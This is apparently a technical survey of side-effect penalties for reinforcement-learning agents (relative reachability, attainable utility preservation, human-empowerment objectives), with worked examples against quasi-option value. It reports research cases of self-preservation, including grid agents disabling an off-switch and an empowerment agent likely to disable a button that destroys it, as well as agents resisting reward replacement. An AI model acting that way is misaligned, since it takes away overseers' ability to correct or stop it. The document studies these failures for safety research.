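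Last, the agent has to obey the objective it receives. In the game it does, because it aims to maximise the true reward from the beginning and the human never sends a false message. An agent that pursues its provisional reward function as an end in itself has no such reason to accept a replacement, and it may use the options it has preserved to prevent one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for ways to construct goals that allow updates. The grid-world scores can't detect this failure, since they are calculated as if every agent follows the best possible policy from step 10 onwards, whether or not it would.

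## Preserving reachable states and future tasks

Designers can use the recursion for U only if they can write down a prior over reward functions, which is hard in practice. Reachability methods require only a model of which states lead to which others. Each method still contains an assumption about what the owner might want later, even if its designers never state it.

### Keeping the starting state reachable

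The crudest method requires the agent to always be able to return to its starting state. Moldovan and Abbeel use a softer version, in which a robot must be able to return with a chosen probability. A designer who imposes the strict rule assumes that the only thing the owner might want later is to have everything put back as it was, and that this matters more than any task.

The rule protects the vase in the box task. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, because nobody can put an egg back in its shell. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, whereas the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase. A constraint ignores this difference because it forbids irreversible actions whatever the reward. In the clearing example, an agent that expects to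 learn how much the wood is worth should clear it if clearing pays more than 7 today, but the constraint would stop it however much clearing paid.

The agent must also recognise a state with no way back before entering it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested robots that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table and can't retrieve anything that falls off. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Robots whose surroundings were reset after each episode had no such failures. When the researchers added a shelf below the edge, objects fell just as often, but the arm could always retrieve them.

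In a simpler navigation task, methods that train an agent to return to its start failed in the same way. They rely on practice, and an agent can't practise leaving a trap with no exit. One method, MoReFree, which plans with a learned model of the world, eventually found a route past the trap, but only after falling into it while exploring.

### One vase or a hundred

A penalty is more flexible than a constraint. At each step, the agent receives

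R(s, a) − λ · d(s′; b)

where d measures how far the new state s′ is from the baseline b, for example the starting state. A large reward for the omelette can now outweigh the broken eggs, while the few seconds saved by knocking over the vase can't.

The simplest choice of d is based on reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

Reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᵣ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is the reachability discount, a number no greater than 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever getting from x to y.

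The unreachability penalty, d = 1 − Reach(s′, b), reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has broken an egg for an omelette already receives the maximum penalty and has no further reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues note in their later paper that setting the kitchen on fire would not increase the agent's penalty.

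Some recent methods have the same weakness. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is the estimated chance that the agent will return to its previous state within a fixed number of steps. This penalises each new irreversible action, which is an improvement, but an action that breaks a hundred vases still receives the same penalty as an action that breaks one. Because Φ is based on the agent's own behaviour, an action that the agent could undo but never does also counts as irreversible.

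Sorstkins and colleagues' agent had over 99.8% fewer falls in CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent walks along a cliff edge, and its average return rose by 55%. This is weak evidence for the penalty, because they found that most of the gain came from a second mechanism, which returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move. A simulator can do that even when the agent could not have undone the move itself.

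For agents that call software tools, *POLAR* (2026) computes a graded reversibility score from a formal description of how actions relate to each other. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately keep an action's reversibility separate from how much the owner would lose if the action were never undone. For example, an email to one stranger and an announcement to a million people both fall into their highest class. They warn that reversibility is no substitute for assessing severity, because even an action that someone can make up for later may do serious harm first.

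### Counting every state that is lost

Krakovna and colleagues made the penalty depend on the amount of damage by considering every state instead of only the baseline. Relative reachability is the average fall in how easily the agent can reach states, compared with the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ over all states y of max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s′, y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states.

Their worked example is a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the baseline, with both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the one with only the second broken. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty is therefore 2/4 = 0.5.

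With a discount, the penalty is (1 + γᵣ)/4, or 0.4975 at γᵣ = 0.99. This is slightly lower than without one because the state with only the second vase broken was already one step away. Discounting also penalizes reversible changes. If the agent moves a chair across the room, every state with the chair in its old place is a few steps further away.

The penalty now grows with the damage, but only slightly. In a room with a hundred vases, each vase the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach.

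| Vases broken, out of 100 | Unreachability | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 1 | Almost 1 |

Breaking all hundred vases carries only twice the penalty of breaking one, and the seventh vase adds less than 0.01. An agent that has to break a few therefore has little reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability, used as an estimate of option value, assumes that the owner may later want any state, with all states equally likely to be wanted and worth the same. The weight it gives an object therefore depends on how finely the designer describes that object. Suppose the agent's world contains a forest that is either standing or cleared, and a vase that is either broken or holds one of nine kinds of flower. Breaking the vase rules out nine-tenths of all states, while clearing the forest rules out only half.

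The formula doesn't include the size of the stakes. If the clearing example has only two states, standing and cleared, the penalty for clearing is 0.5 whether the wood might be worth 24 or 2,400. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding a weight for each state, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also note that reachability depends on the time needed to reach a state but not on the cost. If the agent could restore the wood in one step by spending 1,000, the formula would treat the wood as almost perfectly preserved.

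The formula replaces every gain in reachability with zero, so the agent also gets no credit for new options, unlike in the delayed specification game. This keeps the agent from making up for a broken vase by creating some unrelated possibility. An alternative measure, empowerment, allows such substitutions because it measures how much influence an agent's actions have over future states, which can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another.

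Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, since it needs the distance between every pair of states. In a large world the agent can rarely restore any state exactly, so the paper proposes giving partial credit for reaching similar states, which requires someone to decide which differences matter.

### The Box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the penalties in Box, a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move. To take the quickest route, the agent has to push the box down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. If the agent takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back later.

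Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, because even if the agent can push the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the quicker one however strongly the penalty is weighted. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the route that pushes the box into the corner, because the agent loses every state in which the box is somewhere else.

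The researchers scored the agents on a scale where 0 meant pushing the box into the corner and 1 meant taking the safe route. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent without a penalty and the agent with the unreachability penalty both scored 0, while relative reachability scored close to 1. The researchers tried eight values of λ and kept the one that did best on the designers' true objective, which the agents never saw. This makes the failure of unreachability more convincing, since none of the eight values prevented it, but it also means that relative reachability was tested under favourable conditions.

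Today's language models can make the same mistake. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the Box task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without mentioning safety. The corner route earned a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the safe route earned 43 on both. Without further help, Gemini consistently took the corner route, and Claude usually did. Letting the models reflect on their rewards between rounds didn't help, and in some cases they wrote themselves a rule against moving away from the goal.

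Both models typically found the safe route within two rounds when they received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. Someone had to recognise the danger before a warning could be given, but Gallego argues that flagging a bad step is easier than writing a rule against it in advance. The warnings must be fairly accurate, because Claude's score fell back to 35 when at least 10% of the harmless steps also triggered one.

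### Preparing for an unknown next task

Relative reachability works in Box, but the only justification for its formula is that it seems sensible. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from an explicit assumption about the future. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as put flowers in the vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase.

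Their agent acts as though its current task will be followed by one unknown task, which starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. In addition to its task reward, it receives

λ · D(s) · Σ over tasks i of F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i. Each task is to reach one goal state, for a reward of 1, so its value Vᵢ(s) is E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps to the goal. Every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|. The sum is therefore the average attainable utility A(s) for a uniform prior with one reward function per goal state.

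D(s) is the probability that the new task arrives. It is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the paper interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At γ = 0.99, a new task arrives with probability 0.01 per step, or after 100 steps on average. In the delayed specification game, designers can set the arrival rate p and the discount factor separately, but here p is always 1 − γ, so raising γ to make the agent more patient also makes it expect the next task later.

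The factor 1 − γ also stops the agent from collecting extra reward by postponing the end of its task. If the agent stays in state s forever, it receives λ(1 − γ)A(s) at every step. The discounted total is λ(1 − γ)A(s)/(1 − γ) = λA(s), the same reward it would get for ending the task there immediately.

In the two-state version of the clearing example, with γ = 0.99, an agent at the standing wood has already reached one possible goal and is one step from the other, so A = (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. From cleared land it can satisfy only a request for cleared land, so A = 0.5. Clearing therefore reduces the agent's future-task reward by 0.495λ. This is slightly less than the 0.5λ penalty under relative reachability, because clearing also brings one of the two goals a step closer.

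A second version of the reward gives no credit for reaching a goal sooner than a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would. In the wood example, this raises the loss from clearing to 0.5λ, which matches relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods give the agent the same incentives whenever actions have predictable outcomes.

Rewarding an agent for keeping its starting state reachable is another special case, in which the only possible next task is to put everything back. The uniform prior includes that task but gives it no more weight than any other, so the prior is useful when the current task already rules out a return to the start.

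The experiments tested this directly. In Soko-coin, the agent must collect two or three coins among an equal number of boxes, and it can push a box into a position where the box gets permanently stuck. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't finish the task without making some permanent change. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The table gives the average number of avoidable side effects per episode in Soko-coin, Box, and Vase.

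| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the start reachable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, neural-network estimate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable avoided the vase but did no better than an ordinary agent in the other tasks. Once it had collected a coin, it could no longer return to its starting state, so it had no reason to avoid pushing the boxes against the walls and did so to save time. The exact future-task agent went around the boxes.

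The exact method became impractical with only three boxes. The neural network, which estimates how hard it is to get from one state to another, scales better. In the largest task, though, it still allowed about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent. The researchers also required these agents to earn only 90% of the task's full reward, which gave them a little more freedom to sacrifice reward.

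Krakovna and colleagues justify their simple tasks by noting that many complex tasks break down into simple ones. If the agent leaves two vases intact, for instance, it can later do a job that involves both. This is a reasonable argument about which options to keep, but it doesn't help with their relative value, because every goal still has a reward of 1. They suggest learning F from human feedback, which would help the agent predict which tasks are likely. The goals would also need different rewards to represent the stakes.

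### Goals that people could reach

All of these methods measure what the agent itself could still do. That is a poor guide to what its owner has lost if, say, the agent locks the owner out of a room but keeps the key. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals that people could reach. A goal is a set of states, and C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person in state s would reach goal g if they tried. They describe C as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. A person's power, measured in bits, is

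log₂ Σ over all goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that the measure favours reliable options. In an earlier version, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare someone who can choose between two certain outcomes with someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all. With ζ = 2, the first sum is 2, or one bit of power. The second is 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits.

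Taking the logarithm solves the problem of the hundred vases. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's power over two unrelated parts of the world add up. If every arrangement of the vases is a possible goal and delays don't matter, each broken vase halves the number of goals a person can reach. This reduces their power by one bit per vase, or a hundred bits for all hundred.

Heitzig and Potham make this measure the agent's whole objective instead of adding it to a task reward, and they study the results in simplified models. When the agent can't undo a command, it asks for confirmation, because obeying immediately would take away the person's chance to correct a mistake. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and their discount factor is 0.99, it asks once and then obeys. The agent will usually let people pause it. Less reassuringly, it will probably disable a button that destroys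 it, because people would permanently lose its help.

Measuring how many goals a person can achieve is safer than measuring how much influence they have. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may choose an interface with many irrelevant settings over one through which the person could achieve everything they might want. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the measures compared agreed on the best state only about half the time.

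But the sum over goals still gives every goal the same weight, so losing a vase and losing a forest can each count as a loss of one bit. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum with an average over a prior that changes as the agent learns what people want. The agent could then give more weight to likely goals, but it would need the kind of prior that reachability methods were meant to avoid.

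## Preserving attainable utility

Counting the goals that people could reach requires a model of how people behave. Attainable utility preservation needs only a few extra reward functions, which designers can draw at random. Turner and colleagues proposed it for an agent whose designers will correct its reward function later. The agent still pursues its task reward, but it loses some of that reward whenever an action changes how well it could do under the extra functions.

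### Calculating the penalty

The designers first choose a set of auxiliary rewards. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave each state a random number between 0 and 1. For each auxiliary reward, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could collect under that reward if it took action a now. It then compares the action with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

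The vertical bars mean that a rise counts as much as a fall.

The size of this sum is arbitrary, because multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes none of the best policies but makes the penalty ten times larger. The agent therefore divides it by the total it could collect after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Its final reward is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

In this example, the wood has only two states, standing and cleared, and γ = 0.9. The table uses three invented auxiliary rewards, each with a fixed value per step in each state.

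| Auxiliary reward | Pays if standing | Pays if cleared | Q-value of waiting | Q-value of clearing | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.00 | 2.70 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 7.05 | 7.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.10 | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 22.05 | | 7.65 |

Under the first reward, an agent that clears gets 0.9 now and 0.2 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7. If it waits, it can keep the wood forever and collect 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Under the second reward, cleared land is worth more, but an agent that waits loses only a little because it can still clear one step later.

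The scaled penalty is 7.65/22.05, or about 0.35. With λ = 0.67, the default in the original experiments, the penalty reduces a task reward of 1 for clearing to about 0.77. Waiting never incurs a penalty, because it is the baseline against which the agent compares each action.

### Why random rewards can protect the right objective

None of these three rewards has to resemble what the owner wants. Suppose a reward gives 0.1 more per step for a standing wood than for a cleared one. If the agent clears the wood, it loses 0.1 at every later step, a discounted total of 0.9. If the reward instead gives 0.1 more for cleared land, the agent gains only 0.09 by clearing at once, since it could have cleared one step later. The loss from a permanent change is therefore ten times the gain in this example, and 1/(1 − γ) times the gain in general.

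About half of all random rewards will be higher for the standing wood than for cleared land. If the designers draw five, the chance that all five are higher for cleared land is 1 in 32. A small random set will therefore usually contain at least one reward under which clearing is a serious loss.

Turner and colleagues argue that attainable utilities under different rewards tend to rise and fall together. If they didn't, designers would need to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects. In the experiments, five were enough. That is good evidence of a correlation in these grids, where a state is little more than the positions of the agent and one or two objects. A reward that assigns a random number to each state therefore inevitably depends on where the crate is. In a more detailed description of the world, most states would differ only in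 things nobody cares about, such as the arrangement of dust, and most random rewards would mainly reflect those differences.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a result that covers every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the true one. If an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most

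(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, this is about 4.7, while the total attainable utility could be as high as 33. Easily reversed actions therefore incur a small penalty and can do little damage to the true objective. But an action with a small penalty isn't necessarily easy to reverse, because a permanent action may barely affect a handful of auxiliary rewards.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

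Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for becoming more capable as well as less capable, because designers can correct an agent only if it lets them. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, then avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve under almost every auxiliary reward. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

They tested this in a grid world called Correction, where the agent can reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch that otherwise shuts it down after two steps. The best outcome is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in Correction and in two other grids: Options, where the side effect is trapping a crate, and Damage, where it is bumping into a person.

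| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, absolute change, compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, absolute change, compared one step ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, absolute change, compared several steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

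Penalising decreases in attainable utility was enough to protect the crate and the person, but not the off-switch. Penalising absolute change wasn't enough on its own either. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so waiting hardly lowers its attainable utility. Turner and colleagues calculate that, with an auxiliary reward for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would make it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996. The successful agent used a model of the grid to compare what would happen if it disabled the switch with what would happen if it did nothing for all nine steps.

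The agent left its off switch alone because it was penalized for large departures from what happens when it does nothing, and staying on would have been one. It did not account for the possibility that its designers might know better. If the designers had needed the agent to switch itself off, the same penalty would have discouraged it from complying.

Quasi-option value never penalises a gain in options. Suppose that, before the first period of the clearing example, the agent could obtain seeds that would let it restore a cleared wood at no cost. It could then take the 6 from clearing today and still choose between the land and the wood after the news, for a total of 23 instead of 17. An economist would count the extra 6 as a benefit. But if the agent used the two possible objectives as its auxiliary rewards, the absolute penalty would penalise this gain, because attainable utility under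 the objective that values the wood at 24 would rise from 24 to 30.

The economists had no reason to include such a penalty, because their planner makes both decisions and nobody else needs to overrule the second. Designers who want to be able to correct an agent do have a reason, but it concerns control of the agent rather than the value of information. The penalty also discourages harmless gains, like the seeds. Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, is 65% confident that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal is better than penalising gains under other reward functions.

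### SafeLife

The original grids had a few dozen states and one possible accident each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent can create or destroy nearby cells, and it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. Its task is either to build grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones.

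The task reward ignores green cells, which play the same role as the vase in the box task. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with the pattern that would have formed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the side-effect score.

The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, because an agent could not learn values for a reward that assigned a separate random number to each of billions of states. The agent learned Q-values for the auxiliary reward over the next million steps, then usually trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million more. This version of the penalty averages over the auxiliary rewards and has no scaling term.

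The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. In that task, episodes also grew longer, from about 470 steps to 780. Each training run took eight hours instead of six on a graphics processor.

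A higher reward is surprising, since a penalty should make the task harder. The researchers suspect that the penalty also acted as a hint that sped up learning, so the scores may not measure the effect of preserving options alone. A simpler penalty for changing any cell from its starting value did better on side effects in two of the tasks. But the agent earned less reward with it in all four, and usually earned nothing where new cells appeared at random.

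Although the auxiliary rewards were random, the way they were generated mattered. When the researchers skipped the compression network and used a random combination of the pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, but only slightly or not at all in the others. Adding more auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grids, but in SafeLife four or eight worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why.

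They also tested the agents on their training levels. In further runs of the first task, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, and the default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. But for each number of levels, even the worst version of the penalty they tried was better than no penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the absolute difference to language-model agents but replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers.

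### Whose options are preserved

As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, just as the future-task reward does. Quasi-option value belongs to whoever benefits from the later choice, such as a household robot's owner.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for what other people will be able to achieve after it has finished. On reaching a final state s′, it receives an extra

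γ · α · Σ over V of P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that a later user might have, P(V) is its probability, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to later users. If later users act as well as they can, the sum is the average attainable utility A(s′), calculated with their abilities instead of the agent's. The V's can also represent the possible goals of one owner who has not yet decided what to do.

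The researchers compared this with a future-task reward in a simulated kitchen. Each cell in the table lists the extra steps the agent took, followed by the extra steps the next user needed.

| Extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| The agent's own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
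| The next user's future return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent has to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. The agent and the next user have the same abilities, so both extra rewards work. In Peanut, the next user has an allergy. An agent that plans for its own return only wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, so the allergic user still can't cook. In Salt, a tall agent puts the salt on a shelf that suits itself but not the shorter person who needs it next. In Cookies, either reward leads the agent to preheat the oven for someone else.

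The comparison did not include attainable utility preservation, but the auxiliary Q-values usually used in that method also assume the agent's own abilities, so the method would give the agent no reason to disinfect the kitchen or choose the lower shelf.

A second version counts how many people could start a task. In its example, the agent must leave a key in one of three places, and five people might need it later. With α = 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α = 5, it chooses a room that four can enter, and with α = 25, it walks to the common area, where all five can get the key.

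Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that wrong probabilities could make the agent do harm, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. Designers therefore still need a prior, which must now cover other people's abilities as well as their goals.

### Objectives based on human power

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure of human power on a robot in a small grid, where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside.

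More options are not always better by this measure. In the later theory, Heitzig and Potham consider an agent that decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. They derive a best number of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ is how strongly the measure favours reliable options. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the agent would offer about six. They also warn that an agent increasing people's power might gain even more power for itself, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Their objective does not penalize this, whereas an absolute penalty on attainable utility might.

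In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) designed a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment. When a programmer is typing something predictable, the next few words have little influence on what happens later, so the assistant can write them. The researchers trained it to continue only while a language model assigned high probability to the programmer's next words, then stop and leave the decision to the programmer.

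In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary completions.

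This result is promising for assistants that leave decisions to people, but it provides little evidence about irreversible actions, since a programmer can delete a bad suggestion. Users' preferences are also an unreliable guide to whether their options are preserved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

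Protecting the user can still take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this by placing an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grids. It trains one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. It then checks whether the bystander has less influence over future states with either one than with an assistant that moves at random.

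This happened in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The rate was highest for the goal-inferring assistant when it could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. With the same ability, the assistant that increased the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, probably because it already expected the bystander to move.

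Yang and colleagues argue that penalties based on reachability or the agent's own attainable utility can miss this kind of loss. The states that matter to the bystander may still be reachable, but only if someone else brings them about.

They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward as a result. The researchers weighted both people equally, but note that there is no correct answer to whose options should come first.

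## Checking a penalty against the value of information

Relative reachability, the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation all lower an agent's reward when it loses options. As published, none of them makes this reduction smaller when nobody will learn anything. They put a fixed premium on flexibility and do not measure the value of information.

A general formula shows why. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty are both special cases of

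d(s′; b) = Σ over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s′))

Each x is a source of value, such as a state to reach or a reward function to maximise. Vₓ is how much of it the agent can attain, wₓ is a weight, and f determines how differences in Vₓ count, for example by ignoring gains. A designer can use each of the owner's possible objectives as an x and its probability as wₓ. But no term depends on whether anyone will find out which objective is right.

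### The four tests

The table applies the four tests to the clearing example and gives each method's penalty for clearing, before multiplying by λ. Relative reachability and the future-task reward use the two-state version, with γᵣ = 1 and γ = 0.99. For attainable utility, the auxiliary rewards are the two possible objectives, which is more favourable than random rewards. Clearing then reduces attainable utility by 0 under the objective that makes the wood worthless and by 14 under the other, an average of 7. The scaled version divides the total reduction of 14 by the 34 the agent could collect after waiting.

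| Version of the example | Quasi-option value | Relative reachability | Future-task reward | Attainable utility, unscaled | Attainable utility, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 7 | 0.41 |
| Test 1: no news in time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 7 | 0.41 |
| Test 2: wood certainly worth 24 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 14 | 0.58 |
| Test 3: only a survey that is right 55% of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 7 | 0.41 |
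| Test 4: every payoff doubles | 10 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 14 | 0.41 |

To pass the first three tests, a method must score zero in each, and no method scores zero in any of them. Only unscaled attainable utility passes the fourth. In the second test its penalty doubles, because it measures how much value clearing the wood would lose under the one objective that remains possible. That loss is a good reason to keep the wood, but it has nothing to do with learning.

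The future-task reward cannot pass the first test, because it is defined as if another task is always coming. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that, without discounting, the future-task reward is a special case of their reward for what later users can achieve. Their version accepts value functions of any size, so a designer could include the stakes and pass the fourth test. It would still fail the first test because it has no term for the chance that news arrives.

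Designers could choose λ to reflect the missing information, setting it to zero when they expect no correction. They would then have to work out the value of information themselves, and the published experiments did not choose λ that way. For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest λ that still let the agent complete its current task, so a task with a larger reward can allow a larger λ even if nobody will correct the objective.

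### Counting the expected reward twice

Clearing the wood lowers average attainable utility from 17 to 10. The loss of 7 consists of 2 for the standing wood's ordinary advantage over cleared land and 5 for quasi-option value.

An agent that maximises expected reward without anticipating news values clearing at 16 and waiting at 12, so its calculation already includes the 2. If a designer also subtracts 7 from clearing, the agent compares 9 with 12 and waits. That is the right choice if news is coming, but the penalty makes waiting look better by 3 when it is better by only 1.

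The extra 2 changes the decision when clearing pays 8 today. Clearing is then worth 18 and waiting is worth 17, but the agent scores clearing at 11 and waiting at 12, so it waits. With a charge of 7, the agent clears only if clearing pays more than 9 today, although the correct threshold is 7.

A charge of 7 would be right for an agent that counts only what it earns before the news. Such an agent would compare 6 − 7 = −1 with 0 and wait, by the correct margin of 1. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli derived the exact penalty for the delayed specification game on this principle, which is why it requires a lower discount factor.

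Designers could also double-count the simple option value. In Traeger's investment example with γ = 0.9, a reinforcement learning agent that can still invest next period already includes the simple option value of 0.9 in its Q-value for waiting. It needs a correction only for the quasi-option value of 0.45.

### How scaling removes the stakes

Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by total attainable utility because the size of a random auxiliary reward is arbitrary. But when the auxiliary rewards are the owner's possible objectives, their size measures how much the owner could gain or lose, and dividing by the total removes that information.

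Suppose a designer chooses λ ≈ 12.1, so that the scaled charge of 0.41 becomes 5, which equals the quasi-option value. If every payoff then doubles, the quasi-option value rises to 10, but the charge is still 5. The agent compares 32 − 5 = 27 with 24 and clears the wood, although clearing is worth only 32 and waiting for the news would be worth 34. Turner and colleagues prove that if designers multiply the task reward by a constant, they must multiply λ by the same constant to keep the agent's policy unchanged, so the designers have to adjust λ themselves when the stakes change.

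In their experiments, the scaled penalty for reaching the goal is the same in every grid. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect nothing more under any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals the scale, and the ratio of the two is 1. Reaching the goal is therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never does it.

### The cost of a fixed charge

A fixed charge leads to the right decision only in some situations. The table shows what the agent earns in the clearing example, leaving out the charge. The agent maximises expected reward and doesn't plan for news, but it uses any news that arrives.

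| Charge for clearing | News certain to come | No news coming |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Clears and gets 16, losing 1 | Clears and gets 16, losing nothing |
| Above 4 | Waits and gets 17, losing nothing | Waits and gets 12, losing 4 |

No single penalty is right in both columns. Too much caution loses four times as much value here as too little, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of news is above 80%.

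The second row also assumes that the charge ends when the news arrives. If it continues, an agent facing a charge above 10 will leave a wood standing even after learning that it is worthless, so it gets 12 on average with or without news. Quasi-option value falls to zero once there is nothing left to learn, but attainable utility preservation has no rule that removes the penalty after designers correct the reward function.

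### When a penalty would equal quasi-option value

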